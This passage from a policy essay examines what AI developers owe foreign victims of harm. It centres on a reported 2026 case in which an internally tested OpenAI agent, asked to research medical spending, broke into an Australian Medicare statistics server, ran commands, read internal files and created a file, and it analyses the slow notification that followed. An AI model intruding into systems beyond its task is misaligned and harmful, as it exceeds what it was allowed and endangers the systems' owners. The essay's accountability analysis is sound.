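None of these definitions limits the harm by the victims' nationality or location, so Emeka's death would count as much as Ana's. Companies often revise such documents, so later versions could be narrower. But these versions are more inclusive than the 2003 federal guidance, and much more inclusive than the limits on surveillance that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the American military.

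The monetary threshold in OpenAI's definition favours rich countries, as California's $1 billion threshold does. An attack could wipe out a year's output in Emeka's country without reaching that threshold. A threshold that also measured damage as a share of a country's economy would cover such an attack. Neither the definition nor California's law specifies how much risk of severe harm is acceptable.

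The developers' definitions exclude most of the harm that AI models have done so far. Developers can still owe duties to people affected by smaller incidents, and an incident in Australia showed how easily a developer can fail to meet those duties.

### The duty to warn, and the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare website's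 server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, among other information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. The government was much angrier about how long it took to find out about the incident than about the damage.

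| Stage, in Australian dates | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI and Services Australia, which runs the website |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 days | Services Australia |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the email came 84 days after 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.

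The first stage was a failure to detect the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old test runs after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Services Australia had not detected it either. A duty to warn is worth little without a duty to monitor, because nobody can warn of something they do not know about.

The second stage is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because false reports waste recipients' time. But for at least 29 days OpenAI had a record of a way into a government server, and the government did not know about it. A criminal who found the same flaw could have used it during that time. OpenAI could have reported the suspected flaw at once and sent the details later.

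OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the warning. It wrote to an address where the public can report security problems, and Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the news took several more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had a duty to make sure someone responsible had read the warning, but a host state also needs a contact point where staff read urgent messages and know whom to tell.

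On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI would in future notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident, he said. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying, "It is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had already told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

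The 48-hour notice suggests that the earlier delay was avoidable, though one quick report does not show that the new practice will last. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

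Australia does not have that law yet. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that they included mandatory reporting. The published wording is weaker, since Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check the review's findings about who was at fault.

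It is also unclear whether the breach was illegal (Arab48, 2026, relaying AP). Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without an investigation, the claim that the breach was lawful is weak. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

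The best basis for the duty to warn in this case is that OpenAI's own agent caused the intrusion and OpenAI knew something that Services Australia needed to know. Neither fact depends on Australian citizenship, so OpenAI would have owed the same warning to a hospital in Emeka's country. Dependence does not support the duty here, because the website did not rely on OpenAI. The test for inescapable effects supports it only weakly, since the harm was minor and better security might have prevented it.

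Emeka's country might have had more trouble getting one. Albanese could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company sent a senior executive to Sydney. A poorer government with a small market could not count on either, and it might lack the staff to confirm a flaw or notice that a warning was missing. A fixed deadline, such as 48 hours for a first notice, would help such a government most, because the government would not have to rely on its influence.

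### Supplying protection and repairing harm

People who know about a danger may still be unable to do anything about it. A hospital needs a repair, staff who can install it, and perhaps a backup system. Host states can stock medical supplies and maintain hospitals' computers. Developers can supply repairs and defensive tools, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and richer states can help pay for the rest.

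As with Glasswing's repairs, a developer's repair helps only the hospitals that install it. Suppose a repair stops 90% of attacks on hospitals that install it, but only 30% of a country's hospitals do. If attackers choose hospitals at random, the repair stops 27% of all attacks. A perfect repair would raise this to only 30%, whereas getting 80% of hospitals to install the existing one would raise it to 72%. An auditor should therefore check how many hospitals have installed a repair as well as whether the developer has published one.

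The basis of a duty affects how much the developer owes. Dev's hospital relies on the developer's model and pays for it, so it can reasonably ask for help with that model. Emeka's claim to pandemic supplies is mostly a humanitarian claim on everyone who could help. But if the developer made the pandemic more likely by releasing a particular model, it owes him more than others do because it created part of the need.

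Repair comes last because it is often impossible, as when someone has died in a pandemic. Compensation can still help rebuild a hospital's computer system, replace lost wages and support victims' families. The party that caused the harm should normally pay, whatever the victims' citizenship. The host state should provide emergency care without waiting for a finding of fault.

Victims abroad have trouble even reaching the people who could help them. Anthony and colleagues note that large technology companies often keep their policy and responsible AI teams at headquarters, usually in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and other local business. Someone who complains to the nearest office may find nobody there with authority over the problem. A developer could fix this cheaply with a complaints office that accepted claims from any country, answered them within a fixed time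 and published the number of claims it had paid.

That would not be enough if several developers' models had contributed to an attack and nobody could prove which one mattered. Shue's duty to create institutions is useful here. If four developers had combined annual revenue of $40 billion, a levy of 0.5% would raise $200 million a year for a compensation fund. After five years the fund would hold $1 billion and could pay victims without proof of which model the attacker had used. It should still recover money from any developer that had been careless, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones.

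Australia's plans cover repair in much less detail than the other duties. According to Arab48, developers would have to secure their models, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards. The list does not include compensation. Penalties would go to the government, so someone who lost money in an attack might get nothing even if the regulator punished the developer.

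### Cost and competition

The five duties together could be expensive, but their costs vary widely. Once a developer has found a problem, emailing a foreign hospital about it costs almost nothing, whereas delaying a major release by three months might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Objections to the cost of a delay therefore don't apply to the email.

Monitoring and checking cost more than the email. Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. But a company that runs agents on the internet already has to pay for some monitoring to know whether they work as intended, and looking for foreign victims as well as domestic ones probably adds little to the cost.

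Competition is a more serious problem. If A makes its developer wait, a rival elsewhere may release an equally dangerous model first. A's precaution would then impose a burden without removing much of the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that new Chinese models have intensified the competition among developers.

Rivals may undo some of the precaution's benefit, but this does not automatically reverse the earlier calculation. The precaution prevented 500 expected deaths and imposed losses equivalent to 100 deaths. If rivals undo less than 80% of that benefit, it still prevents more than 100 expected deaths and is worth taking. A government should therefore ask how soon a rival is likely to release a comparable model and how good that rival's safeguards are, not just whether a rival will release one.

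OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust the decision if an independent body reviewed it.

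States can also reduce the pressure by acting together. In a world of 25 states, each with 4% of the population, a state that bore the whole burden of the precaution would give up the equivalent of 100 lives to save 20 of its own people. If all 25 shared the burden equally, each would give up the equivalent of 4 lives and still save 20. Even governments that cared only about their own citizens would have a reason to agree. Each would also be tempted to leave the burden to the others, so the agreement would need some way to check compliance.

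### Sovereignty and the limits of authority abroad

A government that accepts duties to foreigners often has no authority to carry them out in another country, but it can do most of the important work at home. It does not need anyone's permission to require a domestic developer to test a model, delay a release, keep incident records or notify a foreign hospital. These steps give the government no power over the hospital or its patients.

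Supplying protection can require consent. If A's developer searched a foreign power company's network for flaws without permission, it would be breaking in, even if it meant to help. The search could damage the network, and the company could not tell it from an attack. The developer should offer its tools and wait for an invitation. If a host state refuses help with its own systems, A has met its duty by making a serious offer.

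A still has its other duties when a foreign government refuses its help. Emeka's government is entitled to decline A's software to avoid depending on A, but declining it does not give A permission to expose Emeka to a pandemic. A dictator's refusal is also weak evidence of what the people he rules would want, so A should still publish warnings that they can read without going through him, as long as the details would not help an attacker.

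Sovereignty also gives host states some power. Australia plans to regulate companies that want to operate frontier AI there, and a company that values the Australian market will probably comply. But the agent that broke into the Medicare website was an internal OpenAI system, not a product OpenAI was selling in Australia. A developer with no Australian customers could cause the same kind of breach and have much less reason to answer an Australian regulator.

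In such a case, the host state has to rely on the developer's home state. A could require its developers to report incidents to any government whose systems were affected, preserve the evidence and cooperate with that government's investigators. It could fine developers that did not comply, using its existing courts and officials. Emeka's government could then get a warning without having a large market or authority inside A.
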